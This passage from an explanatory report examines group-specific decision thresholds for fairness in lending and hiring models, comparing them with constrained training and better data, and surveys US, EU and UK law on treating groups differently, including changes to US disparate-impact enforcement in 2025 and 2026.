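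A measure meant to help women left five of them worse off, a small number in a test set of about 4,500 people. Lowering the threshold for women can't make any woman worse off. Thresholds also keep the order within each group, so no woman loses her place to a woman with a lower score.

The study then repeated the comparison on five public data sets. The last column gives the ratio that group thresholds reached at the constrained model's accuracy:

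| Prediction | Ordinary model | Blind model with constraint | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult data) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Bank customer subscribes | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Credit card default | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Employee leaves | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customer leaves | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

On two of the five datasets, the constraint made the ratio slightly worse. On the credit card data, it also cut accuracy from 82% to 74%, which made it easy for the thresholds to perform better. The constrained method dates from 2017 and uses an approximation, so newer methods may do better. However, the theoretical result doesn't depend on the method. If a blind rule and a pair of group thresholds select the same share of each group, the blind rule can't be more accurate, provided the thresholds apply to people's true probabilities.

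Another drawback of the blind model is that a developer can improve its results by adding inputs that indicate a person's group but are irrelevant to the job. Its scores also no longer estimate any single quantity, because they combine a person's chance of success with an adjustment for the group that the person resembles.

### One predictor with separate thresholds

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) go further in separating prediction from decision. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, they write that "a preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator". They argue that a college should use the best available predictor, including race if it helps, and address fairness in how it uses the predictions, for example by setting different thresholds. In their admissions example, including variables such as race could improve both equity and efficiency.

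A model that takes race into account can help a disadvantaged group. Suppose that test scores predict college grades better in one group, and school grades predict them better in the other. A model that ignores race has to give each input the same weight for everyone, so it ranks some applicants in the wrong order in both groups. A model that uses race can weight the inputs differently for each group and rank its applicants correctly. If the college then admits a fixed number from each group, it gets stronger students from both. It can therefore admit more disadvantaged students before the average college grades of those admitted fall below what the race-blind model achieved.

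This argument is about how applicants are ranked within each group, which moving the thresholds can't improve. A college that uses a blind model's scores and only moves the thresholds is following half of what Kleinberg and colleagues recommend.

### A test with 11,000 models

Researchers have published hundreds of papers that claim to improve on group thresholds. Cruz and Hardt argue that many of the comparisons were unfair because the new method often started from a better model, which would have made it more accurate regardless. They also argue that researchers usually set the thresholds to remove the gap between groups entirely, while the new method removed only part of it.

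Cruz and Hardt solved both problems with a step they call *unprocessing*. Suppose a plain model is 81% accurate with a gap of 30 points between groups, and a constrained model is 79% accurate with a gap of 10. Nobody can say which is better. So they take the constrained model's scores and choose a threshold for each group that maximises accuracy, ignoring the gap. This might give 80%. The plain model's scores now look more useful, and the next step is to set thresholds on them that bring the gap down to 10 points. If the result is at least 79% accurate, the constraint has gained nothing. (These figures are invented.)

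They applied this to five prediction tasks from American census data, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each, and to a smaller medical survey. For each test they trained 1,000 models, with 50 versions for each of 20 combinations of a learning algorithm and, in most cases, a fairness method. They then picked the model whose scores allowed the highest accuracy and calculated thresholds for a range of permitted gaps, in steps of one percentage point.

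In every test, setting thresholds on that single model matched or beat every other method at every size of gap, within the margin of error. Methods that altered the data did poorly, and the one that re-encodes people's records reduced the gap only by making the model much less accurate. Constrained training did better, but the resulting models varied widely in how much they reduced the gap.

On three of the five census tasks, the best scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing time may explain this, since some of these methods take much longer to train. A developer can therefore include such models in the search for good scores, then set the thresholds separately.

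Cruz and Hardt measured gaps in true and false positive rates, not the disparate impact ratio. For selection rates, the case for thresholds rests mainly on the proof that group thresholds are the most accurate solution when scores are true probabilities. Cruz and Hardt's benchmark also covers only tabular data, where gradient boosting comes close to the best possible scores, and they say their results are less certain on the smaller medical data. Theorists have constructed cases in which setting thresholds on a good model falls short. The benchmark also doesn't help a lender that can't use group membership when it decides.

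### Mixed results in 2026

Sakata and Fukuchi did measure selection rates. Besides testing their own method, they compared ordinary threshold search with two methods that train a new model for every target. Their measure combines accuracy and equality, and higher is better:

| Data | Threshold search | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| COMPAS | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
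| Face photographs (CelebA) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Face photographs (UTKFace) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Threshold search did better than both retraining methods on Adult, better than one of them on CelebA, and worse than both on COMPAS and UTKFace. The COMPAS results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance, but the loss to FairBiNN on UTKFace looks real. On a second measure, which penalises poor results at any of the targets, threshold search did better than both methods on all four data sets. So retraining sometimes found a better compromise but was also more likely to produce a bad one. The comparison did not include unprocessing, and some of the differences may come from better scores.

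These results qualify the 2023 benchmark's findings most clearly for images. For tabular data, the difference on COMPAS is too small and noisy to overturn a result from 11,000 models.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* shows when group-specific thresholds are worth trying, though it didn't test retraining. Fairlearn's tool narrowed the gap in selection rates in nine of the 14 cases where it started above 20 percentage points. Four of the five failures disappeared when the study ignored very small groups. The fifth was a random forest that predicted students' results in mathematics and had memorised its training data. Thresholds tuned on that data widened the gap from 23.5 points to 36.3, while thresholds tuned on held-out data cut it to 0.7, though some of that success was probably luck because the whole data set had only 395 students. The tool also widened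 the gap in three of the four cases where it started below five points, so a lender whose groups already have similar selection rates should leave its thresholds unchanged.

### When better data or a new model wins

Moving a threshold can't fix a model that ranks people poorly. If the model's scores don't separate good borrowers from bad ones within the disadvantaged group, lowering the threshold means approving more people almost at random. In the first example, only 40% of these additional borrowers would repay.

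Chen and colleagues recommend finding out why a model makes more errors for one group before constraining it. An institution can check whether it has too few cases by training the model on samples of increasing size and plotting each group's error rate. The errors usually follow a curve of the form

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training cases and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If the groups' curves are still converging, more cases will narrow the gap. On the Adult data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the difference between women's and men's false negative rates by 40%. An institution with 1,000 cases that gave up accuracy to close this gap would be paying for something that more data could partly provide.

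If the curves flatten at different levels, the institution may need a different kind of model or new variables. Chen and colleagues looked for parts of the Adult data where the model's false negative rates differed between women and men. Among managers and executives, it missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. "Manager" covers many different jobs, so a more detailed job title might help the model identify high-earning women.

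*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) proposes collecting additional data about individuals in disadvantaged groups. Unlike deleting variables, this could improve both fairness and accuracy. For example, a lender might ask applicants with a short credit history for records of their rent payments.

Training a separate model for each group is riskier when data are scarce. It worked reasonably well for Besse and colleagues on the Adult dataset, but in Chen and colleagues' preliminary tests it raised the error rates of both groups because each model had fewer cases to learn from.

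Better data may still leave the selection rates far apart. Even a perfect model of incomes in the Adult dataset would have a selection-rate ratio of 0.36. Better scores do help the lender find more of the creditworthy people in each group. If the lender then lowers a threshold, it knows more precisely whom it is approving and at what risk.

### When the group is unknown at decision time

A lender may have group labels for past applicants, perhaps from a survey, but not for new ones. It can still reweight the old data or train with a constraint, then leave group membership out of the finished model. It can also adjust the thresholds without the label. Zeng and colleagues derive the most accurate rule for this situation. It needs an estimate of g, the probability that someone with a given set of inputs belongs to the disadvantaged group. For a target ratio τ, the reasoning behind the earlier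 threshold formulas gives

threshold = 1/2 − (λ/2) × [g/p0 − τ(1 − g)/p1]

This formula equals t0 when g is 1 and t1 when g is 0. With groups of equal size, a target of 0.8 and λ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.45 for someone who certainly belongs to the disadvantaged group, 0.54 for someone who certainly doesn't, and 0.495 for someone with an even chance of belonging to it. The less accurately the inputs predict group membership, the larger λ has to be, and the more accuracy the lender loses.

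This formula expresses the hair-length rule. A short-haired woman would face a higher threshold than a long-haired one, and a long-haired man would benefit. The lender can at least see this happening, whereas the same effect is hidden in a constrained model.

*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) describes a simpler method for models that use group membership as an input. The method scores each person twice, once as a member of each group, and averages the two scores, so it doesn't require knowing the person's real group. Across nine combinations of data set and model, this reduced the gap in selection rates by up to 38% and kept accuracy within half a percentage point of the original model's.

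The method cannot be set to a target ratio, and it does not change the proxies. Garivier's logistic regression approved 6.7% of women and 27.2% of men, a gap of 20.5 points. Even if averaging cut that gap by the full 38% and left the men's rate unchanged, the ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's would be only about 0.53. The actual reduction would probably be much smaller, because recording the refused women as men changed the decision for only 23 of 2,702.

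## Whether the law allows different thresholds

US federal law expressly forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on an employment test for applicants of different races or sexes, even to reach a ratio of 0.8. Lending law and European employment law have no rule this explicit, but they usually treat a lower threshold for one group as direct discrimination and allow it only in narrow cases. Merely measuring the ratio is lawful in most places if the institution can lawfully get the group data.

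The method is vulnerable to legal challenge because it openly treats groups differently. In the worked example with 1,000 applicants per group, lowering t0 to 0.45 approves 120 disadvantaged applicants and still refuses 200 advantaged ones with the same score. Each of those 200 could point to a written rule that treated them differently because of their group, whereas someone who suspects a proxy inside a model has far more to prove.

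### The American ban on separate cut-offs

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work. Section 703(l), which Congress added in 1991, forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" for them or otherwise alter their results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*).

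That wording covers more than thresholds. An employer that recalibrates a test separately for each race adjusts the scores, even if the new scores are more accurate. Separate formulas for each group have the same problem. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) describes a hypothetical city that promotes firefighters based on a written exam and a field test. The written exam predicts success well for white candidates but not for others, and the field test does the reverse. The city would have a good statistical reason to give the written exam a weight of 75% for white candidates and 25% for everyone else, but doing so would still break the law.

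As Bent reads *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006), even an otherwise valid affirmative action plan must obey section 703(l). In that case, a federal appeals court held that a city had used different cut-offs when it separated exam scores by race and sex. In a 2001 case about Chicago firefighters, another appeals court said that adding ten points to every black candidate's score, or shifting scores until each group had the same average, would violate section 703(l).

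### The federal job test that led to the ban

Congress wrote section 703(l) to end a programme that had applied group-specific thresholds nationally. The programme used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of twelve short tests of cognitive, perceptual and manual skills. The Department of Labor believed the GATB could help select workers for all 12,000 kinds of job in the American economy. About 30 state employment agencies used it to assess about 600,000 applicants a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*.

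If agencies had ranked everyone by raw score, they would have referred few black and Hispanic applicants to employers. The department therefore encouraged states to convert each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group, a practice that became known as *race-norming*. A raw score of 300 might put a white applicant at the 45th percentile and a black applicant at the 83rd. Agencies referred applicants in order of percentile and did not tell employers which group an applicant belonged to.

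The National Academies gave an example from one family of jobs, in which a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a within-group score of 70. An agency that referred everyone with 70 or more in effect set t0 at 283 and t1 at 327. It was also aiming for a ratio of about 1, because the same share of each group scores above any given percentile, as long as the applicants resemble the workers whose scores the department used to calculate the percentiles.

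A committee of the National Academy of Sciences defended the practice in 1989 as scientifically justified. The test predicted job performance only modestly, and a weak test wrongly rejects a larger share of capable people in the lower-scoring group. The bank in the first example has a similar problem with creditworthy applicants.

Politicians of both parties were less persuaded. President George H. W. Bush vetoed a civil rights bill in 1990 because he feared it would lead employers to hire by quota, and some people believed it would have required race-norming. The following year, Representative Henry Hyde proposed a ban on score adjustments, but the House Judiciary Committee defeated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*. Senator Alan Simpson introduced a similar bill that would also have prevented plaintiffs in disparate-impact cases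 from winning by showing that adjusted scores would have narrowed the gap. Neither bill passed, but a compromise that autumn contained the clause that became section 703(l).

### Is an algorithm's score a "test"?

The statute doesn't define "employment related tests". Bent argues that the term leaves out most hiring algorithms, and first compares it with the wording of neighbouring provisions. Title VII's disparate impact provision, which Congress added in the same year, covers any "employment practice". The Americans with Disabilities Act refers to "qualification standards, employment tests or other selection criteria". Since Congress used broader wording in those provisions, the argument goes, it meant this one to be narrower.

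The legislative history supports the same reading, because the 1991 debates were about ability tests like the GATB. Bent gives the example of an employer that, under a valid affirmative action plan, interviews white applicants with a high school grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75. The employer uses different cut-offs for a hiring criterion, but Bent sees nothing in the text or the debates that would make that criterion a test. On that reading, a model that predicts success from such facts about a person would not be a test either.

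This is a reasonable reading for software that ranks people by their CVs. It is much weaker for products that give applicants tasks, such as pymetrics' online games, because it would be hard to convince a judge that the games were not a test. Congress also replaced Simpson's phrase "ability tests" with the broader "employment related tests", which could include tests of personality or behaviour.

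Even if an employer wins this argument, Title VII separately forbids it to refuse to hire someone because of race or sex. A plaintiff can prove a violation by showing that the trait was a motivating factor, even if other factors played a part. If the thresholds t0 and t1 are 0.45 and 0.5, group membership decides the outcome for everyone who scores between them.

The employer would then need the defence that the Supreme Court created in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). Those decisions allowed voluntary affirmative action plans that addressed a manifest imbalance in the workforce, did not unnecessarily harm other workers and were temporary. Bent thinks that many ways of using race in an algorithm could meet these conditions, but that a target of equal selection rates is the most likely to fail the requirement that the plan be temporary. A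 plan is allowed to help an employer *attain* a balanced workforce, but a permanent target of equal rates, such as the disparate impact ratio, looks like a means of *maintaining* one.

### Push-ups and equal burdens

Courts have been more lenient about physical tests. Jay Bauer, a trainee at the FBI Academy, did 29 push-ups on a fitness test that required 30 from men and 14 from women. He lost his place and sued. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that an employer may set different numbers for men and women, because they differ physiologically, if the numbers are equally burdensome for each sex.

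The FBI's reasoning mostly does not apply to hiring scores. The FBI argued that 14 push-ups by a woman and 30 by a man show the same level of fitness. When a hiring score is calibrated within each group, an employer who lowers the threshold for one group accepts people with less of the quality that the score measures.

The reasoning would fit a *miscalibrated* score better, because different thresholds could then represent the same standard. But Bent's imaginary city makes the same argument, and it fails for race. It is uncertain whether a court would accept it for sex outside fitness testing, and an employer that tried it would be taking a considerable risk.

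### *Ricci* and the conflict between two duties

An employer with a low ratio may be sued for disparate impact by the group selected less often if it keeps its test, but it may be sued for disparate treatment by the other group if it adjusts the results. The Supreme Court dealt with this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams to firefighters who wanted promotion. On the exam for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The black pass rate was 0.54 times the white rate. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results, so nobody got promoted. A group of mostly white firefighters who had passed then sued.

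The Court ruled for them by five votes to four. Throwing out the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The justices accepted that the pass rates were far below the four-fifths line. But New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were not related to the job, or that it had refused an equally good alternative with less impact, and it had neither. (The numbers were small, too. The logarithmic formula gives a 95% interval of 0.27 to 1.10 for the ratio of 0.54.)

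The National Association of Scholars' *The Score* notes that Justice Kennedy's majority opinion cited the ban on race-norming. Kennedy argued that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it certainly may not take the larger step of discarding the test for the same reason. An employer with strong evidence that its test is unlawful may be able to drop the test, but section 703(l) still prevents it from keeping the test and setting a lower cut-off for one group.

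*Ricci* left employers more freedom before anyone takes a test, when they may consider how to design it to give every group a fair opportunity. This favours alternatives to group-specific thresholds. A developer could compare several models on past data and pick one with a better ratio and equal accuracy, as the random forest had on the Adult data. The developer could then apply a single threshold to everyone, so no applicant's result would depend on a recorded race or sex.

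### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Since then the federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability itself. In September 2025, following an executive order by President Trump, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) announced that it would end investigations of workplace charges that rested only on disparate impact. Representative Bobby Scott wrote to the EEOC's chair about the announcement.

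The main legal argument comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, issued on 9 June 2026, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines, including the Uniform Guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, were unconstitutional. Nearly every job requirement has an unequal effect on some group. The office argued that an employer who risks liability for every such effect will protect itself by making decisions based on race, and that the government may not pressure employers to do what the government itself is forbidden to do.

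The office proposed reading the statute more narrowly rather than striking it down, so that liability arises only where the circumstances suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would have to show only that its practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless a plaintiff proved otherwise. The plaintiff would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and name an alternative that works equally well and has less disparate impact.

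This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, the 1971 case that created the doctrine. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against Duke Power because it considered the effects of a practice decisive. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the facts showed a serious risk of intentional discrimination. The Court did not give that reason, though it may be true of Duke Power, which had segregated its workforce. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991 without mentioning intent. The Office's opinion guides federal agencies, but courts are free to disagree with it.

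The Office of Legal Counsel states that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Read literally, this would also cover alternatives to group-specific thresholds, such as reweighting the training data, training with a constraint on selection rates, and perhaps choosing between two models because of their selection-rate ratios. *Ricci* seems to allow more at the design stage than this literal reading would. Until a court settles the matter, an employer is safest if it can justify each change by better prediction or closer relevance to the job.

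The EEOC withdrew its 1979 affirmative action guidelines a few weeks later. The guidelines described when an employer could take race or sex into account to correct an actual or likely adverse impact. The commission voted on 29 June, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 July, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026). Employers could previously defend an affirmative action plan by showing that they had relied on the guidelines in good faith. DirectEmployers (2026) warns that this defence does not cover anything an employer does after the withdrawal.

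*Weber* and *Johnson* remain good law because an agency cannot overrule the Supreme Court, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out. But their future is uncertain. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a unanimous Court held that plaintiffs from majority and minority groups must meet the same standard of evidence, so the 200 refused applicants in the worked example would not need stronger evidence if they belonged to a majority group. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists *Ames* among the EEOC's reasons for withdrawing the guidance.

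The Uniform Guidelines were still formally in place in early December 2026. The EEOC's agenda had scheduled their final withdrawal for November, to take effect in January 2027, but no news of publication had followed the White House review by then. The National Law Review quotes the commission's statement that the withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. The federal personnel office's removal of references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations has limited practical effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*.

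Most of this makes group-specific thresholds riskier, and none of it makes them safer. An employer that adopted them to satisfy the four-fifths rule would break a statute, while the rule is only a guideline that its main sponsor is about to abandon.

### Who can still sue

Section 703(k), which provides for disparate-impact claims, is still in the U.S. Code, and only Congress can repeal it. Workers can sue even if the EEOC refuses to investigate. Disparate-impact claims about age come under another statute, which the Justice Department's opinion does not cover. In 2025, a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to proceed together with such a claim in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applications.

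Employers therefore still have a reason to measure their selection rates. But an employer that sets thresholds by race to avoid a disparate-impact suit may instead face a more expensive suit for intentional discrimination. Under Title VII, a worker who wins a disparate-impact case can get back pay and a court order, while a victim of intentional discrimination can also claim compensatory damages and, from private employers, punitive damages.

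The ban in section 703(l) of Title VII doesn't cover age or disability. The Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) that federal age law does not stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones, and the Americans with Disabilities Act does not let people without a disability sue because an employer favoured someone who has one. Federal law would therefore allow an employer to lower the threshold for applicants over 60 or for disabled applicants, though some states also protect younger workers. Title VII also allows businesses on or near a reservation to prefer Native Americans who live there, if they announce the preference publicly.

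### Credit, colleges and other agencies

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other traits in any part of a credit transaction. This covers cut-offs, though the Act has no specific clause about them, because a bank that applies t0 to women and t1 to men treats applicants differently by sex. The bank in this report's examples could not lawfully set different thresholds by race or sex as a general lending policy in the United States.

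There are two exceptions. The regulation under the act lets a lender consider the age of an applicant who is 62 or older in that applicant's favour, so a lower threshold for older borrowers is possible. It has also allowed *special-purpose credit programmes* for a class of people who, according to the lender's written plan, would otherwise be refused credit or get worse terms. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop commercial lenders from defining these programmes by race, colour, national origin or sex, and to end disparate-impact claims under the act. A lender should check the current regulation before relying on the programmes or the old rules on disparate impact.

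The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard ended the general use of race in college admissions. Five years earlier, Kleinberg and colleagues had used a college that set different thresholds by race as their main example. An American college that followed their advice today would lose in court.

Other agencies have made changes like the EEOC's. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule for schools in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases that summer, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to decide by race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Housing law, which covers mortgages, still recognises disparate impact under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, although the Court also warned against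 racial quotas in that case.

### State and city rules on automated hiring

Several states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using artificial intelligence in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. California's regulations of October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems. Under these regulations, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant to a claim, and employers must keep the data for four years.

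New York City requires a yearly independent audit of automated tools that substantially assist hiring decisions. The employer must publish the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish an impact ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although publication creates pressure to improve the ratio.

An employer can't set thresholds by race or sex to satisfy a state or city law, because Title VII overrides any such law that would require or permit a practice Title VII forbids. To comply with both federal law and state or city law, an employer has to change the inputs, the training data or the model, or replace the test. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI included an exemption for measures to redress past discrimination, but the legislature postponed the law before it took effect, and a state exemption could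 not have lifted the federal ban.

### Positive action in the European Union

In EU law, *positive action* means measures that help an underrepresented group. The treaties and the equality directives permit it within limits, which the Court of Justice set in a series of cases about women in public employment.

In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a rule in the German city of Bremen that automatically gave a job to a woman over an equally qualified man when women held less than half of the posts. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that let the employer choose the man if reasons specific to him outweighed the preference for the woman. So a preference between equally qualified candidates is lawful only if the employer assesses each candidate individually.

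*Abrahamsson* (2000) is the case closest to a lower threshold for one group. The Court rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex over a better-qualified one of the other sex, unless the difference in their qualifications was very large. If the score measures merit, thresholds of 0.45 for women (t0) and 0.5 for men (t1) work the same way, because a woman with 0.46 gets the job ahead of a man with 0.49.

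A lawful tie-break can still improve the ratio. Suppose an employer has 500 places and the applicants from the worked example, 1,000 from each group. It first accepts the 300 people who score 0.90. That leaves 200 places for the 300 people tied at 0.70, 100 of whom come from the disadvantaged group.

| How the employer fills the last 200 places | S=0 accepted | S=1 accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
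| Lottery among everyone tied at 0.70 | 167 | 333 | 0.50 |
| Disadvantaged applicants first | 200 | 300 | 0.67 |

The second row shows the largest effect a tie-break could have, which individual assessments would reduce in practice. An automated rule that always put one group first would have the same fault as Bremen's rule.

The Court has allowed more preference at earlier stages of selection. In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted rules in the German state of Hesse that reserved half of certain training places for women and guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where few women worked. It reasoned that an interview or a training place gives someone an opportunity but doesn't decide who gets the job. An employer therefore has a better case for different thresholds if it uses a score only to choose whom to interview than if it uses the score to hire, although the women in Hesse still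 had to meet every requirement for the post.

Separate directives forbid discrimination by sex and by racial or ethnic origin in loans and insurance. The Court ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that insurers could not keep charging men and women different premiums, even where statistics supported the difference. These directives also allow positive action, but a bank would have to show that lower thresholds compensate for a real disadvantage and go no further than necessary.

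### The United Kingdom's tie-break

Section 159 of the Equality Act 2010 contains a similar rule for recruitment and promotion. An employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or underrepresented group only if that person is "as qualified as" the other candidate. The preference must be a proportionate way to address the disadvantage, and the employer may not have a standing policy of favouring the group. A fixed lower threshold for the group breaks both the equal-qualification requirement and the ban on standing policies.

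Cheshire Police treated all 127 candidates who had passed an interview as equal and then gave preference to those from underrepresented groups. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom the force had rejected, won an employment tribunal claim against it in 2019. The tribunal did not accept that everyone above a low pass mark was equally qualified. By the same logic, an employer could not create ties by rounding every score from 0.4 to 0.6 to the same value and then break them by group.

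Disability is again an exception, because treating a disabled person more favourably is not discrimination against others under the act. For services such as lending, section 158 allows proportionate steps to help a group overcome a disadvantage. A different threshold might qualify, but a bank would first have to explain why advice, better data or another product would not be enough.

### Lawful access to group data

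Group-specific thresholds require using people's group membership both to calculate the thresholds and to make each decision. Several laws permit the first use but restrict the second.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to some kinds of data, including data on ethnic origin, religion and health, but not to data on sex or age. It also largely forbids fully automated decisions based on the protected data. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice widened the effect of these rules by holding that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

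Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process specially protected data to find and correct bias. High-risk systems include most tools for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the exception applies only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data, must not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

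Under that deletion rule, a provider could use ethnic data to measure the ratio, reweight the training set or compare models, and then delete the data. Separate thresholds for two ethnic groups fit the rule less well, because applying them always requires the ethnicity of each new applicant. The article also doesn't make it lawful to treat groups differently. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to extend the exception to institutions that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk, and to postpone the high-risk rules, so the version in force needs checking.

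British law is more explicit. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity. This permission does not cover processing for decisions about a particular person, which a group-specific threshold requires.

American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race or sex, except for mortgages and certain internal tests, so outside auditors often have to infer them. Employers may ask, and larger ones have long had to report the makeup of their workforce to the government. In July, the EEOC (2026) voted 2–1 to propose ending those reports. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, argued that disparate-impact analyses and employers' own assessments still need the data. Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and other states have their own reporting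 rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC votes to scrap 60 year old workforce demographic reporting requirements*. Those reports cover employees, but an auditor calculating selection rates also needs data on the applicants the employer turned away.

### Where the method stands

| Setting | Different thresholds | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| US hiring tests, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin | Barred | Section 703(l) |
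| US hiring scores that may not be "tests", same traits | Contested, with a high risk | Title VII's general ban; *Weber* and *Johnson* weakened |
| US physical fitness tests, by sex | Possible if equally burdensome | *Bauer v. Lynch* |
| US hiring, favouring older or disabled applicants | Possible under federal law | No federal claim for those passed over |
| US lending, by race or sex | Barred as a general policy; special programmes contested | Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
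| US lending, favouring applicants aged 62 or over | Possible | Exception in the credit regulation |
| US college admissions, by race | Barred | Supreme Court decision of 2023 |
| EU hiring, by sex | Barred if a weaker candidate wins; tie-breaks possible | *Abrahamsson*; *Marschall* |
| EU interviews and training places, by sex | Possible for qualified candidates, within limits | *Badeck* |
| EU lending, by sex or ethnic origin | Contested | Narrow room for positive action; data rules for ethnic origin |
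| UK hiring, by race or sex | Barred beyond individual tie-breaks | Equality Act, section 159 |
| UK hiring, favouring disabled applicants | Possible | Equality Act exception |
| UK lending, by race or sex | Contested | Equality Act, section 158; data rules for race |

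## Arguments for and against treating groups differently

Much of the law against separate thresholds rests on the moral objection that two people with the same score should get the same decision. Critics also argue that equal approval rates can hide unequal standards, and that easier approval may not help the people approved. How strong each objection is depends partly on facts an institution can check, such as whether its records are accurate and whether it has a fixed number of places.

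### The same score, a different decision

If the threshold is 0.45 for one group and 0.5 for another, the bank will approve one applicant who scores 0.45 and refuse another with the same score solely because they belong to different groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) defends a single threshold because it holds everyone to the same standard. With a single threshold and accurate scores, the bank never refuses one applicant while approving another who is less likely to repay.

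The usual reply is that people did not have the same chance to reach that standard. Suppose two applicants to an engineering course both score 0.45, but one went to a school with good laboratories and the other to a school without a physics teacher. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell accept in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that unequal treatment may be necessary where equal treatment would entrench an earlier disadvantage. They call this "levelling the playing field".

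Someone who makes this reply may be predicting that the student from the poorer school will do better than the score suggests, which a calibration table can test. If 55% of such students pass, the score is wrong, and correcting it should satisfy even a strict believer in equal treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example from Broward County, where women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who applied one threshold to those scores would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel would include gender in the risk estimate and then use one threshold.

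The reply may instead be about what people deserve. On this view, the student should get a place because of the obstacles they faced, even if their chance of passing really is 45%. A calibration table can't settle whether this view is right. But group membership is a crude measure of disadvantage. A lower threshold for an ethnic minority helps a surgeon's daughter who belongs to it and does nothing for a poor applicant who doesn't. Data on family income or schooling would fit the argument better, and Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest collecting such data.

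### When the records are wrong

Equal treatment is harder to defend if the scores come from biased records. Suppose that a company's managers gave good reviews to every advantaged employee who deserved one, but to only four in five of the deserving disadvantaged employees. A model that learns from these reviews will give disadvantaged applicants 0.8 times their true chance of doing well. An applicant with a true chance of 55% will score 0.44. For 100 such applicants, the records and the truth lead to opposite conclusions:

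| | According to the reviews | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 44 | 55 |
| Errors if the company rejects them all | 44 | 55 |
| Errors if the company hires them all | 56 | 45 |

Lowering the threshold to include these people seems to add 12 errors but actually removes 10. The right threshold for this group is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, which corresponds to a true chance of 50%. An auditor who measured accuracy against the same reviews would report that the correction reduced accuracy.

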